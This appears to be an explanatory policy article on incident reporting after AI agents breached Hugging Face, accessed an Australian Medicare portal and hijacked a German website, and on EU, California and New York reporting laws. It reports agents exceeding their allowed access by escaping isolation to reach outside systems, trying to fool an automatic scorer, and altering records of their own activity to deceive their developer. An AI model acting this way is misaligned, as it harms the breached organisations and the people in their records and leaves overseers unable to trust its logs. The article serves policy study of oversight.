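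The August reports also corrected an important part of OpenAI's first account. In July, the company thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI had asked to investigate, found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI added that its version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack gained them nothing. A developer who relied on the July account might have secured the answers without addressing the real cause.

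### What the outside investigators could not examine

METR said that OpenAI had given it about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and called this "an excellent precedent". But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the first signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. OpenAI's report covers some of this but leaves out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell how strongly the agents were pushed to find a solution at any cost.

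Other organisations still used the information that became public. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which appeared on 27 July. The security company Elastic matched each stage of the attack to rules that customers can switch on to detect similar behaviour. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw its agents had used to reach the internet, and says it has improved its own monitoring and isolation of models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure made it easier for others to disclose their own incidents, though they may have been preparing to do so anyway.

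### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. That was 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out and at least ten weeks after the access.

OpenAI had needed only a day to announce its part in the Hugging Face breach. One difference between the cases may explain this. Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in and told the public, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't check what the agent saw, close the route or warn the people whose records might be involved until the developer tells it. A developer may need time to confirm what happened, but it can send a short warning first and the details later, as the European Union requires of manufacturers whose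 products attackers are exploiting.

Outsiders can't assume that a developer will eventually report every incident. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website.

### Legal duties to report

Developers of the most capable models have legal duties to report some incidents, but these duties leave out many events like the two just described.

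| Law | Deadline | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay. A voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Most incidents without serious harm, and possibly models the developer never puts on the market |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Most incidents without death, injury or a catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | The same as California's |

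All three reporting rules require the developer to notify officials, but none requires it to notify the victim. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require that if the agent accessed personal information. The EU has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but it has postponed the main rules for these systems until at least December 2027.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why the Hugging Face breach may fall outside the American laws. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially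 higher risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. The August investigation found that the agents had altered records of their own activity to fool the scorer. That makes deception easier to argue, but it is still doubtful whether the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On 10 August, more than two weeks before those findings appeared, a California official told a hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the laws, that officials may need the details to decide whether the company has to provide them.

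Even when the duty to report applies, the American laws require little more than a date and a short summary. California also requires large developers to send periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). This could give officials some warning about unreleased models. But Arnold and Llerena note that requiring companies to report the results of their assessments, without setting a minimum standard for them, gives companies a reason to assess their models less carefully.

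They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was hurt, and would give officials power to investigate. Such a rule would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare case. It would also produce many more reports, so they suggest periodic reporting for less urgent incidents. By late August OpenAI was itself asking California to amend SB 53, according to Fortune (2026).

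### What detailed reports give away

Attackers can learn from a detailed incident report, especially if other companies have the same weakness. The July disclosures reduced this risk by following the usual order for software flaws. Hugging Face closed the routes into its systems before describing them. OpenAI told the software maker about the flaw its agents had used, and didn't name the product in its first public statement. Elastic thought the attackers' path was familiar and that its existing rules covered such behaviour, which suggests skilled attackers learned little from the description.

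Other developers can learn a lot from facts that are almost useless to an attacker. For example, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Another company can act on this by giving its agents an acceptable way to give up. It can also learn from the warning that reached one team in May but not the leaders who needed it. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the problem, and fear of teaching attackers can't justify that restriction. Fear of lawsuits and embarrassment is a more likely reason, particularly since California's attorney general has opened an investigation.

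Commercial secrecy is a better objection, because a full account of why a model misbehaved may reveal how its developer trained it, which could help competitors catch up. Removing the company's name, as NASA removes a pilot's, wouldn't help much, because so few companies build such models that competitors could often guess the name. A developer could instead give officials the full account in confidence and publish a version without the training details. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, and officials there must consider trade secrets and security before passing them on, as the text published by Counsel Stack shows.

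Confidential reports don't help other developers if they stay in a state office. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict the sharing of information about companies' internal models even with other parts of government. Officials would need enough technical staff to draw lessons from the reports and permission to share those lessons.

A company that reports voluntarily also invites more scrutiny than a competitor that stays silent. A law requiring both to report would reduce this disadvantage, provided that officials had some way to discover unreported incidents.
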